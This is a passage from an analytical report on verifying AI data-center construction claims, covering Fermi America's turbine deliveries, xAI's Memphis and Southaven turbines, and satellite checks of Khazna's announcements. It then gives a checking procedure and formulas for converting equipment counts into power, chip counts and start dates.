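Fermi had also promised an earlier delivery. *Fermi America leases GE turbines for Texas HyperGrid project* (Tracey, 2025) reported that seven leased mobile GE turbines would arrive by the end of 2025 and start running in early 2026. Industrial Info Resources calls the Siemens machines Fermi's first gas turbines in its headline, which suggests that the leased GE turbines had not arrived by February. A headline is weak evidence, but Fermi did not receive its state air permit until February 25, so the leased turbines were unlikely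 to be running before then.

### What the satellite images contradicted

Crews were piling up dirt at the site in late 2025, according to *Trump, atoms, AI and the Texas data center gusher* (Plautz, 2025), and a photographer took aerial pictures on December 9. This evidence did not depend on Fermi's announcements, but it couldn't show whether the project was secure. The prospective tenant's exclusive negotiating period expired on the day of the photographs, and the tenant withdrew two days later.

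Thomas (2026), in *The World's Largest Data Center Is Running Into Trouble*, compared satellite images of Fermi's site from August 2025 to April 2026. Workers began clearing land in October. By April, when Fermi had planned to open its first million square feet, the site looked much as it had in February and had no data-center building. At Abilene, Crusoe had finished a building shell within six months of starting. A Fermi spokesperson said that 100 construction workers remained on site during the pause, while Abilene had 5,000.

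The images contradict Fermi's website, which described the initial phase of construction as complete, unless that phase was only earthwork. They do not contradict the February announcement, because the turbines could still have been in Houston. The turbines could even have been on the site. The roughly 400 truckloads of equipment would cover about three acres if each took up the space of a 40-foot container and they were laid side by side. Someone looking for buildings on a 7,570-acre site could miss that, so the images are only weak evidence that the turbines had not arrived.

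Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* relied on the same images, which Cleanview had shared with Axios, so the two reports count as one source on that point. Axios' interview with Toby Neugebauer, then Fermi's chief executive, is separate evidence. He acknowledged that the project could not move forward without a tenant and that he may have "misunderstood where the supply chain is" for cooling equipment. Tenants typically design the cooling system, so Fermi could own turbines and still be unable to build the halls that would use their power.

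Axios also found a securities filing in which Fermi disclosed that it no longer expected to have roughly 1.1 GW online by the end of 2026. The filing is stronger evidence of delay than the images because the company made the disclosure against its own interest.

By then it was also uncertain whether Fermi would keep the turbines. On March 30, its finance chief told investors that the company might have to "surrender collateral to preserve liquidity." Thomas took this to mean selling some of the Siemens turbines, though surrendering collateral more literally means handing it to a lender. On the same call, Neugebauer said giving up turbines was "not our intention whatsoever." These statements were good evidence of financial strain, but they didn't show that Fermi had sold or surrendered any turbines.

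AJ Bell's *Fermi secures $500 million loan to support energy campus build-out* describes a non-recourse loan that Fermi took to buy three larger Siemens turbines. If a borrower defaults on such a loan, the lender can normally take the equipment but not the company's other assets. Because buyers wait years for new turbines, the lender could probably resell these to another data center. The delivery record would then still name Fermi, even though the turbines were running elsewhere.

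Neugebauer left as chief executive on April 17, and the finance chief left soon after. In May, Fermi America's *Fermi Inc. Outlines Fermi 2.0 Strategic Evolution* (2026) reported about $785 million in new equipment financing and more than 2 GW of generation "secured." The financing made an immediate surrender less likely, although the new lenders probably have claims on equipment too.

### Where Fermi's turbines are now

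The three larger turbines, Siemens SGT6-5000F units of up to 260 MW each, reached Houston in July 2026. They were slightly late, as deliveries were due to start in the first half of the year according to the loan announcement. Both Alliance News' *Fermi receives first turbines for Texas AI power project* (2026) and Fermi America's *Fermi Announces First Siemens Turbines Arrive at Port of Houston* call them the "first" turbines, but the model names show that this delivery was separate from the one in February.

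Alliance News also mentions "commissioning" the equipment, which normally means testing a machine after installation. A turbine at a port has not yet been installed, and Fermi America described these three only as "headed to the Texas Panhandle."

According to the July reports, Fermi had just hired Primoris Services to build the balance of plant (the pipes, cables and other equipment a turbine needs around it) for the six turbines from February. The turbines were therefore almost certainly not producing power in July, wherever they were.

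In August, Fermi announced an agreement with Hillcore Energy Capital for another 2.6 GW. According to Fermi America's *Fermi and Hillcore Energy Capital Announce 2.6 Gigawatt Power Strategic Alliance* (2026), Hillcore would build, own and operate the plant before transferring it, and Fermi would pay nothing up front. Fermi expected the agreement to bring its total to 4.8 GW by early 2029.

Pattanaik (2026), in *Hillcore to build 2.6GW power complex at Fermi Matador site in US*, calls the deal a framework agreement, which does not show that anyone has ordered turbines. If Hillcore buys the equipment, the bills of lading may list Hillcore or a subsidiary instead of Fermi.

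The first solid sign that someone would use the power came in October. ServerNews' *AMD поможет Fermi построить колоссальный ИИ-кампус Project Matador в Техасе* (2026), a Russian report that cites the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, describes an agreement under which the chip designer AMD will provide credit support for the first data center, with 222 MW of IT power. Credit support usually means guaranteeing some of another company's payments. ServerNews files the story under TensorWave, a cloud company that uses AMD's chips, so TensorWave is the most likely tenant. AMD's willingness to take on this risk is better evidence of progress than another turbine delivery, but the data center does not yet exist.

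| Fermi's gas turbines | How Fermi obtained them | Latest evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 GE TM2500, mobile | Lease | Promised for late 2025 | Whether they arrived |
| 3 GE Frame 6B | Refurbished units | On Cleanview's list in spring 2026 | Where they are |
| 6 Siemens SGT-800 | Purchase, apparently from another project | In Houston in February; contractor hired by July | Whether they have reached the site |
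| 3 Siemens SGT6-5000F | Purchase with a $500 million loan | In Houston in July | Whether they have reached the site |

Fermi has very probably brought nine Siemens turbines to Texas, but none of them is likely to be powering a data center yet. Only Alliance News' February rewrite of an announcement places any of them at the site, and the announcement itself does not. Texas road permits for oversize loads from Houston to Carson County, where the site is, would help settle where the turbines are, as would a dated photograph of turbine casings at the site.

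### Counting xAI's mobile turbines

Many of xAI's gas turbines are on trailers, so the company can tow one from its Memphis data center to its power site a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi. An observer who counts the two sites' turbines at different times may count the same one twice.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) counted turbines in overhead images of Memphis. Congressman Frank Pallone's July 2026 letter to Musk, posted by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026), gives counts for both Memphis and Southaven. The letter's later figures for Southaven come largely from court filings, including a declaration that the company filed in June.

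| Date | Turbines in Memphis | Turbines in Southaven |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2024 | At least 16 | |
| By April 2025 | 35 | |
| August 29, 2025 | | 18 |
| October 19, 2025 | 12 | |
| January 6, 2026 | | At least 27 |
| May 9, 2026 | | 57 |
| June 2026 | | At least 60 |

Adding the highest count for each site gives 95 turbines. But the Memphis count fell by 23 between April and October 2025, while turbines were arriving in Southaven. If all 23 moved there, the total counts them twice and there are only 72 different machines. Neither source reports such a move. Pallone asks Musk to list every turbine's model, year of manufacture, dates and locations, and a full answer would show how many were counted twice.

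The power ratings suggest that most of the Southaven turbines did not come from Memphis. The first 16 turbines in Memphis had a combined capacity of about 105 MW, an average of less than 7 MW each. The 60 in Southaven can produce at least 1,445 MW, an average of about 24 MW each. Some of the smaller Memphis turbines could still be among the 60.

A wrong date could hide a move. According to Pallone's letter, xAI added turbines in Memphis between June 2025 and March 2026 until it had 35. Those dates are almost certainly a year too late, because FAS describes aerial photographs showing 35 by April 2025, and the letter cites a newspaper article from that month. A tracker who trusted the letter's dates would think the Memphis fleet was growing when it was shrinking, and would have no reason to suspect that turbines had moved to Southaven.

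An estimate of how many turbines xAI had at one time should add counts from about the same date. If Memphis still had 12 in June 2026, the two sites had at least 72, wherever the machines came from. Mississippi has also granted air permits for 41 other turbines at a permanent plant. These should be added to the 60 temporary turbines only if xAI keeps those after the permanent plant starts.

Musk's purchase of a company with a large fleet of mobile turbines, for about $1 billion according to the letter, will make counting harder. Turbines from that fleet could arrive at an xAI site without anyone placing a new order with a manufacturer. Others may be in use by customers unrelated to AI, so the size of the fleet is a poor measure of the power available to xAI.

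Turbines on site may also be idle. On August 18, 2025, a consultant for the company told Mississippi regulators that 13 turbines would come online by early September. Eleven days later, 18 were on site, so five may have been idle.

In spring 2025, the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were on and that the rest were in storage. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed xAI's use of the turbines, then released thermal images showing heat from 33 of them, which an ordinary photograph would not have captured.

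### Comparing announcements with satellite images

As a test case, FAS also checked the developer Khazna's announcements about a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, against images taken around the same dates. Khazna announced the data center in October 2024.

| Khazna's announcement | What the images showed |
|---|---|
| October 15, 2024: work had broken ground | October 14: a perimeter and disturbed soil, consistent with the announcement |
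| October 2024: the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025 | August 22, 2025: the steel frame was still incomplete; November 13: crews had made significant progress on the roof |
| April 21, 2025: the "steel structures" were complete | April 3: crews had not finished the foundations; May 28 and June 10: foundation work continued |
| April 2025: the first phase would finish in December 2026 | Progress through 2025 was consistent with this date |

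FAS concluded that the April statement about steel was inaccurate. It relied mainly on the April 3 image, but that image was taken 18 days before the announcement, and crews could have worked quickly in between. The later images are stronger evidence because they show foundation work still under way more than a month after Khazna said the steel was complete. FAS allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures," though it is hard to think of a meaning under which the building would have been nearly ready.

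Khazna's original timetable was also inconsistent. The company promised both operation by the third quarter of 2025 and completion within 15 months, but 15 months from October 2024 is January 2026. Khazna may have been counting from earlier work, since an image from May 2024 already shows construction yards. A tracker needs to know when the schedule started before calling a project late.

Khazna was right about breaking ground, wrong or unclear about the steel, and realistic in its later completion date, so each claim needs its own check. One developer's announcements can't show how often companies exaggerate.

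The study also helps check equipment deliveries, because it lists the construction stages that a satellite can follow: clearing, layout, foundations, steel, roof, cladding, outdoor power and cooling equipment, and commissioning. Khazna's site had no finished roof in August 2025, so a report of server racks arriving there that month would have been suspect, or would have referred to a warehouse.

Images are much less useful once a site is finished. For example, FAS notes that parked cars show only that staff are probably there. At xAI's Memphis site, FAS inferred from the size of a new substation that it could supply about 150 MW. But the best evidence of use came from the local utility, which announced in May 2025 that xAI was already receiving 150 MW and expected to receive another 150 MW that fall.

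### A checking procedure

1. **State the claim narrowly.** "Six SGT-800 turbines were at the Port of Houston by February 9" is a claim that a tracker can check. "Fermi has its turbines" combines ownership, location and readiness.

2. **Trace every report to its origin.** Matching quotations and unusual figures are signs of copying. Modern Power Systems, for example, repeats the crane of more than 160 tons and the 36 heavy lifts from Fermi's announcement. Reports with the same origin count once, but an outlet's own photograph or interview counts separately for whatever it adds.

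3. **Find a second kind of evidence that could fail for different reasons.** A press release may exaggerate and a satellite image may be too blurred, but it would be unusual for both to be wrong in the same way. Two companies' satellite images from the same week are less independent, because neither can see indoors. For xAI's Chinese transformers, customs data identified the buyer's affiliate, and local records were needed to connect it to Memphis.

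4. **Look for signs that the claim is wrong.** Useful signs include a site at too early a stage for the equipment, a contractor hired for work that the company had described as finished, a shrinking workforce or a target that disappears from company filings. It is also worth checking what each sign contradicts. An empty field in Amarillo is strong evidence against an early opening, but weak evidence against a landing in Houston.

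5. **Check use separately from arrival.** The first turbines at Homer City were on their foundations more than a year before the plant was due to produce power. An air permit allows a turbine to run but doesn't show that it is running. The US Energy Information Administration's monthly list of generators gives the status of each one, but it relies on owners' reports and may leave out plants with no grid connection.

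6. **Date the conclusion.** "In Houston in July" remains true after the turbines leave, while "in Houston" may not. An old sighting is a reason to look again, especially for equipment on trailers.

### A worked probability update

A simple calculation shows how much each report should change a tracker's confidence that a data center at Project Matador will be running by the end of 2027. All the starting figures are assumptions for illustration.

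Suppose that in January 2026 the tracker gives the claim a 30% chance, so the odds are 3 to 7. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Fermi then announces that six turbines have landed. The tracker assumes a 90% chance of this if the data center will open on time and a 60% chance if it won't, since a struggling developer may still receive machines it has already bought. Multiplying the previous odds by 90/60, or 1.5, gives 4.5 to 7, which raises the probability to 39%.

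In April, satellite images show no building. The tracker assumes a 30% chance of this if the data center will open on time and a 90% chance if it won't, so the odds of an on-time opening fall to a third of what they were. They are now 1.5 to 7, a probability of 18%.

If the tracker had treated the five accounts of the February landing as independent pieces of evidence, multiplying the odds by 1.5 five times would have raised the probability to 76%. It would still have been 52% after the April images. The tracker would have thought the data center more likely than not to open on time, mostly because four news outlets had repeated one announcement.

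The 18% depends heavily on the assumptions. Fermi had paused work to wait for a permit, so a project that would open on time might have been more likely to have an empty site in April than the tracker assumed. If that chance were 60% instead of 30%, the final probability would be 30%, unchanged from the starting estimate. The AMD agreement in October would justify raising the probability again, because a project with no prospect of opening would have had much more trouble finding such a backer.

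## Turning equipment counts into megawatts, chips and dates

A count of transformers or chillers doesn't directly show how many AI chips a site can run, so the table gives a conversion for each kind of equipment.

| Equipment | Formula | Usual inputs | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | Facility MW = MVA per unit × units in service × power factor × loading | Power factor 0.95–0.99; loading 0.8–1.0; at least one spare | About 15%, or a factor of two if the number of spares is unknown |
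| Gas turbines | Facility MW = nameplate MW × running units × altitude factor × heat factor | 3–4% less per 1,000 feet; 0.5–0.9% less per °C above 15°C | About 15%, or more if the number of reserve units is unknown |
| Chillers and cooling towers | IT MW = MW of heat per unit × working units ÷ cooling overhead | 1.5–2 MW per chiller; about 30 MW per large tower; overhead about 1.1 | Within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases |
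| Accelerator racks | IT MW = racks × kW per rack × 1.14 ÷ 1,000 | 120–132 kW and 72 chips for a GB200 NVL72 | About 10% if the model is known |

The transformer and turbine formulas give total facility power. Dividing by 1.2 for a hyperscaler, or by 1.4 for other operators, gives IT power.

The error range for cooling comes from Epoch AI. Manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two, but when the group could compare its cooling model's estimates with other figures, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. The other ranges in the table are rough judgments that assume an accurate equipment count.

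### Transformers and their spares

A transformer's MVA rating covers all the current it can carry, including some that does no useful work because it is out of step with the voltage. The power factor is the share that does useful work, usually at least 0.95 in a modern data center. Operators may also load a transformer below its full rating to make it last longer. A rating plate often lists three figures, such as 90/120/150 MVA, for cooling without fans, with some fans and with all of them, and the highest is the one to use when converting to megawatts.

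Spares make a much bigger difference than any of this. A site with two 150 MVA transformers can lose one and still receive about 142 MW, enough for 102 MW of IT power if the ratio of site power to IT power is 1.4. A tracker who assumed both units carry load would get 204 MW of IT power. A utility filing or a single-line diagram (a drawing of the site's electrical connections) may show how many units the owner relies on to carry load.

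### Turbines away from standard conditions

A turbine's nameplate capacity is its rated output in air at 15°C, sea-level pressure and 60% humidity, according to Brooks in *GE Gas Turbine Performance Characteristics*. When the air is thinner, less of it by mass flows through the engine, and output falls in the same proportion. Hot air is also thinner, but the effect of temperature on output varies by model, so the percentages in the table are only a rule of thumb. Some owners recover part of the loss by cooling the intake air.

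Even an exact model name may not be enough to determine a turbine's nameplate capacity. Siemens Energy's *Industrial gas turbine SGT-800* lists versions from 45 to 62 MW, all before intake and exhaust losses. Weight doesn't help much either, because it varies with how the maker packages the machine. Siemens gives about 285 metric tons for one SGT-800 package and 305 for another.

The number of turbines can change before a project is built. *Dark Gigawatts*, by occamedge, reports that Crusoe registered twelve turbines for its Longhorn project in August 2024, then in January 2025 cut the number to ten and raised the site rating of one model, the Titan 350, from 35 to 38 MW. A tracker using the older filing would have counted two turbines too many and used too low a rating for the Titan 350s. According to the same article, engine-driven generators have separate ratings for standby, variable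 and continuous use. A standby rating assumes that the grid normally supplies the site, so it overstates what the generator can deliver around the clock.

### Heat removed by chillers and towers

Cooling capacity is often given in tons, but a ton means 3.5 kW of heat for a chiller and 4.4 kW for a cooling tower. Confusing the two causes an error of 25%. Permits for cooling towers may give only the water flow, which Epoch AI converts at the standard rate of three gallons per minute per tower ton. The permit for the Google building in Omaha lists 144,480 gallons per minute, or 48,160 tower tons, which is about 212 MW of heat.

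Power supplies and lighting produce heat as well as computers, so the tracker has to divide the total heat by a cooling overhead to estimate the computers' power. This overhead must be between 1 and the ratio of facility power to IT power, and 1.1 is a reasonable assumption.

Leaving out these overheads inflates the chip count. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers at xAI's second Memphis data center by August 22, 2025. It estimated their capacity at about 200 MW, or 1.7 MW each, and considered that enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips. But at 1.83 kW per chip, the servers alone would use all 200 MW. Dividing by 1.1 leaves 182 MW of IT power. After allowing for network equipment, that is enough for about 87,000 chips, roughly 20% fewer.

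### Racks and chips

Schneider Electric gives 132 kW for a GB200 NVL72 rack, while Briefly's *AI is rewriting how power flows through the datacenter* gives 120 kW. Multiplying by 1.14 to include network switches and other equipment outside the racks gives 137 to 150 kW of IT power per rack.

Each chip in the rack draws about 1.2 kW. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other IT equipment and by 1.4 for cooling and losses. One chip therefore needs about 2.9 kW of facility power, and 41% of a site's peak power reaches the chips.

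One megawatt of IT power runs about 480 GB200 chips or 720 of the older H100s, so assuming the wrong generation can throw off a chip count by 50%. If the chip model is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. Having fewer chips doesn't necessarily mean having less computing power, because Epoch AI counts 30,000 GB200s as equal to about 76,000 H100s.

### Why the smallest link sets the limit

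Suppose a 150 MVA transformer at the substation feeds 60 transformers of 2.5 MVA beside the buildings. All 61 ratings add up to 300 MVA, but no more than 150 MVA can enter the site. The same power passes through the large transformer and then the small ones, so adding the two stages counts it twice. If on-site turbines send their power through step-up transformers first, adding all the transformer ratings would count it three times.

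Equipment at the same stage does add up. Two transformers side by side can carry twice as much as one, and a grid connection and a turbine plant can supply a site together. The tracker should add the capacity within each stage, convert each total to IT power and take the smallest:

IT power = the smallest of (power supply ÷ 1.4), (IT power the cooling can support) and (IT power of the installed racks)

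xAI's first Memphis data center shows why both parts of the rule matter. In July 2024 it had only 8 MW of grid power, and its substation could deliver at most 50 MW, according to Lockwood. That would support 36 MW of IT power. Yet Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the site reached 139 MW of IT power on September 2, which would need about 195 MW in total. The 16 turbines photographed in June could add 105 MW, for a total of 155 MW. Either more turbines arrived over the summer or the 100,000 chips were not all running at full power.

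A site can also lose capacity without losing any chips. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had 340 MW of IT power in July 2025 but only 268 MW in September, when workers had removed some chillers and were adding cooling towers. The loss of chillers is a better explanation for the fall than a third substation that looked complete but unconnected, because the building had never received power from that substation. However, xAI's turbine count in Memphis also fell that year.

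### From 2,218 tons of transformers to a rating

The Chinese transformers that Oligarch Watch found in customs data weighed a total of 2,218 metric tons, but the article doesn't give ratings for individual units. Manufacturers' weight tables can at least show what total rating is possible.

JCL Energy's *Three-Phase Padmount* covers the small transformers that stand beside buildings. Luneng Taishan's *110 kV Oil-Immersed Transformer* covers medium and large units from a Chinese maker, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014) covers the largest. The table shows the result if all 2,218 tons were units of one size.

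| Rating of each unit | Weight of each unit, metric tons | Number of units | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 MVA | 3.5 | 633 | 470 MVA |
| 2.5 MVA | 7.1 | 311 | 780 MVA |
| 6.3 MVA, for 110 kV | 33 | 67 | 420 MVA |
| 63 MVA | 83 | 27 | 1,680 MVA |
| 180 MVA | 132 | 17 | 3,020 MVA |
| 750 MVA | 372 | 6 | 4,470 MVA |

The lowest total comes from the 6.3 MVA units rather than the smallest ones, because a 110 kV transformer needs a good deal of insulation and oil whatever its rating. The highest total is more than ten times the lowest, and it could be higher still because these weights include the oil. Luneng Taishan's 63 MVA unit weighs 83 tons with oil but only 60 in transit, when the tank is filled with nitrogen instead. If xAI bought the oil in the United States, the same tonnage could include more transformers.

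The smallest-link rule narrows the range. The shipments included units above and below 10 MVA, so they probably served both the substation and the buildings. If xAI bought equal capacity for the two stages, the rating of each stage would be:

MVA per stage = total tons × (a × b) ÷ (a + b)

where a and b are the MVA per ton of the large and small units. With 63 MVA and 2.5 MVA units, a is 0.76 and b is 0.35, which gives about 530 MVA per stage. That would be eight or nine large transformers and about 210 small ones. Pairing 12.5 MVA units with 0.75 MVA units gives 260 MVA per stage, and pairing 180 MVA units with 5 MVA units gives 870 MVA.

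At a power factor of 0.95 and a ratio of 1.4, these totals would support about 360 MW of IT power, with a range of 180 to 590 MW. Epoch AI estimates 340 MW for Colossus 1, but the close match is mostly luck. The calculation assumes no spares and an even split between the stages, and a different pair of sizes would have changed the result by 200 MW.

The site had also reached 139 MW before any of these transformers arrived. Unless they replaced temporary equipment, they had to supply only the other 201 MW, which needs about 300 MVA per stage. The rest of the 530 MVA could have been spares or equipment for xAI's second Memphis site, or may never have existed.

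Epoch AI's figure is much better supported because it comes mainly from the number of chips. Musk reported 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use the whole site, with more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. The transformer weights are consistent with those numbers, but they would also be consistent with half as much power or nearly twice as much.

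### From 478 MW of turbines to IT power

In July 2025, Fermi America (2025) announced that it would buy six SGT-800 gas turbines, six boilers to recover their exhaust heat and one steam turbine for Project Matador. It gave the set's capacity as 478 MW under standard conditions and "400-plus MW" at the site's elevation.

Both figures are plausible. Siemens gives 135 to 163 MW for two SGT-800s with a steam turbine, so six in the same arrangement should produce 406 to 489 MW. Amarillo is about 3,600 feet above sea level, where air pressure is 12% lower than at sea level. That would reduce the output from 478 MW to about 420 MW.

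The table continues from Fermi's 400 MW. It assumes a 35°C afternoon and a loss of 10%, the low end of the usual range, because a plant with a steam turbine is less sensitive to heat than a gas turbine alone.

| Step | Calculation | Power left |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conditions | | 478 MW |
| Amarillo's elevation | Fermi's estimate | 400 MW |
| Hot afternoon | 10% less | 360 MW |
| One gas turbine out of service | × 5/6 | 300 MW |
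| IT power | ÷ 1.4 | 214 MW |

That is enough for about 102,000 GB200 chips. Treating the full 478 MW as IT power would give about 228,000. If the planned 200 MW grid connection could replace the missing turbine's output, the plant could support 257 MW of IT power on the same afternoon.

Only part of the set landed in Houston. Fermi America (2026) announced the arrival of the six turbines and their generators, but not of the boilers or the steam turbine. It said the six turbines would provide about a third of the project's first gigawatt, which fits six 57 MW turbines running without the steam turbine, or 342 MW under standard conditions. At Amarillo's elevation they would produce about 300 MW, and perhaps 255 MW on a hot afternoon.

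The first data center planned for the site, which has AMD's credit support, would need about 311 MW in total, including 222 MW for IT. The six gas turbines could not supply that on a hot day, even with all six running. Fermi would also need the steam turbine, some of its other gas turbines or grid power, so a tracker shouldn't count the February delivery as enough to power the whole data center.

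### Combining partial counts

Saltgrass Ranch is an invented data center with some evidence of all four kinds of equipment. Satellite images show two 75 MVA transformers connected to the grid, four 35 MW turbines and 56 chillers. The only evidence of racks is a trucking company's post about 30 loads, which would be 300 racks at ten per load.

| Equipment | Assumptions | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
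| Transformers | One is a spare | 1 × 75 × 0.95 | 71 MW of facility power |
| Turbines | One in reserve; 15% lost to heat and altitude | 3 × 35 × 0.85 | 89 MW of facility power |
| Power supply | Grid and turbines run together | (71 + 89) ÷ 1.4 | 115 MW of IT power |
| Chillers | Six are spares; 1.7 MW each | 50 × 1.7 ÷ 1.1 | 77 MW of IT power |
| Racks | 132 kW each | 300 × 132 × 1.14 ÷ 1,000 | 45 MW of IT power |

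The smallest result, 45 MW, isn't a reliable upper limit because other trucking companies may have brought more racks. The chiller count is complete, so it gives a better upper limit. The best estimate is therefore that Saltgrass can run 45 to 77 MW of IT power, or about 21,600 to 37,000 GB200 chips.

The upper limit is uncertain. With the usual factor of 1.4, the chillers could support between 55 and 108 MW. Epoch AI found a similar spread at Stargate Abilene, where six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building. It chose 147 MW, which is below the midpoint of the range, because it considered that value the most trustworthy and consistent with the others.

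The calculation also shows which deliveries to look for next. A third transformer would not raise the estimate for Saltgrass, because the site already has more power than its chillers can use. Twenty more chillers would raise the upper limit to 108 MW. After that, the power supply would soon become the limiting factor.

### How long equipment takes to enter service

Public records rarely give both the day a machine reached a data center and the day it started operating, so most of the intervals below are bounds or planned figures rather than measurements.

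| Equipment and site | First date | Later date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First racks, Colossus 1 | Arrived about July 3, 2024 | Training began July 22 | 19 days |
| First racks, Stargate Abilene | Deliveries began in June 2025 | Training had begun by July 22 | At most 51 days |
| Mobile turbines, Colossus 1 | On site by June 12, 2024; site work began April 24 | 100,000 chips online by September 2 | Probably at most 131 days |
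| Second substation, Colossus 1 | Almost connected on March 6, 2025 | Utility reported supplying 150 MW in May | Probably at most 86 days |
| Third substation, Colossus 1 | Looked complete on September 17, 2025 | Connected by February 11, 2026 | Probably 32 to 147 days |
| Heavy-duty turbines, Homer City | First load arrived September 17, 2026 | First power planned for early 2028 | About 15 to 18 months, if on schedule |
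| SGT-800 turbines, Project Matador | In Houston by February 9, 2026 | About 2 GW planned by the end of 2027 | Up to 23 months, if on schedule |

The rack intervals are the best documented, but they come from two of the fastest and most publicized projects in the industry, so a less hurried owner could take longer. They also cover only the first racks. At Colossus 1, it took about 60 days from the first rack's arrival to bring all 100,000 chips online. If the only evidence is a chip sale, Epoch AI's assumed lag of one quarter is a reasonable starting point.

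Mobile turbines can start within months because they arrive on trailers, largely preassembled. xAI built its first cluster in four months, and SemiAnalysis calls its use of truck-mounted turbines and engines the most impressive of the innovations that made this possible. The 131 days in the table are based on the assumption that the turbines arrived as soon as site work began, so the real interval was probably shorter.

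The two substation intervals start after the transformers were in place. Counting from a transformer's arrival would add perhaps four to eight weeks for assembly, oil filling and testing. The third substation's interval is wide because Epoch AI's timeline has no image between October 19, when construction was still visible, and February 11, by which time the cables were connected. The substation was due to supply the building in the fall, so the true interval was probably nearer the short end.

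Large turbines for a permanent power plant give the longest warning, often more than a year, but only a vague date. Even Fermi's revised target depends on financing and a tenant, according to Converge Digest's *Fermi America Resets Timeline for Project Matador*. A main transformer gives roughly two to seven months' warning, and racks give the most precise date, usually within about a month.

### From an arrival date to a start date

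A data center can start only when the last necessary piece of equipment is ready:

start date = the latest of (arrival date + installation time) for all the equipment the site needs

Suppose the second building at Saltgrass Ranch has its own transformer, which arrives on December 1, 2026. Assembly takes 28 to 56 days and connection another 32 to 147, so the building should have power between January 30 and June 22, 2027.

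The first racks arrive on February 1. If they start running 19 to 51 days after delivery, they would start between February 20 and March 24. But they can't start until the building has power, which could delay them until as late as June 22. If a utility notice then confirms that the transformer entered service on February 10, the range narrows again to between February 20 and March 24.

These dates assume that the building is ready. According to Cleanview, Abilene took 13 months from the start of vertical construction to going live, with crews working around the clock. SemiAnalysis gives 15 months for Abilene and six for Colossus 2, where xAI started with an existing warehouse. The Abilene figures probably differ because the two firms started counting at different stages. If the second building at Saltgrass still had no roof on February 1, the racks would probably be going into storage, and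 their arrival would be little help in predicting when the building will open.
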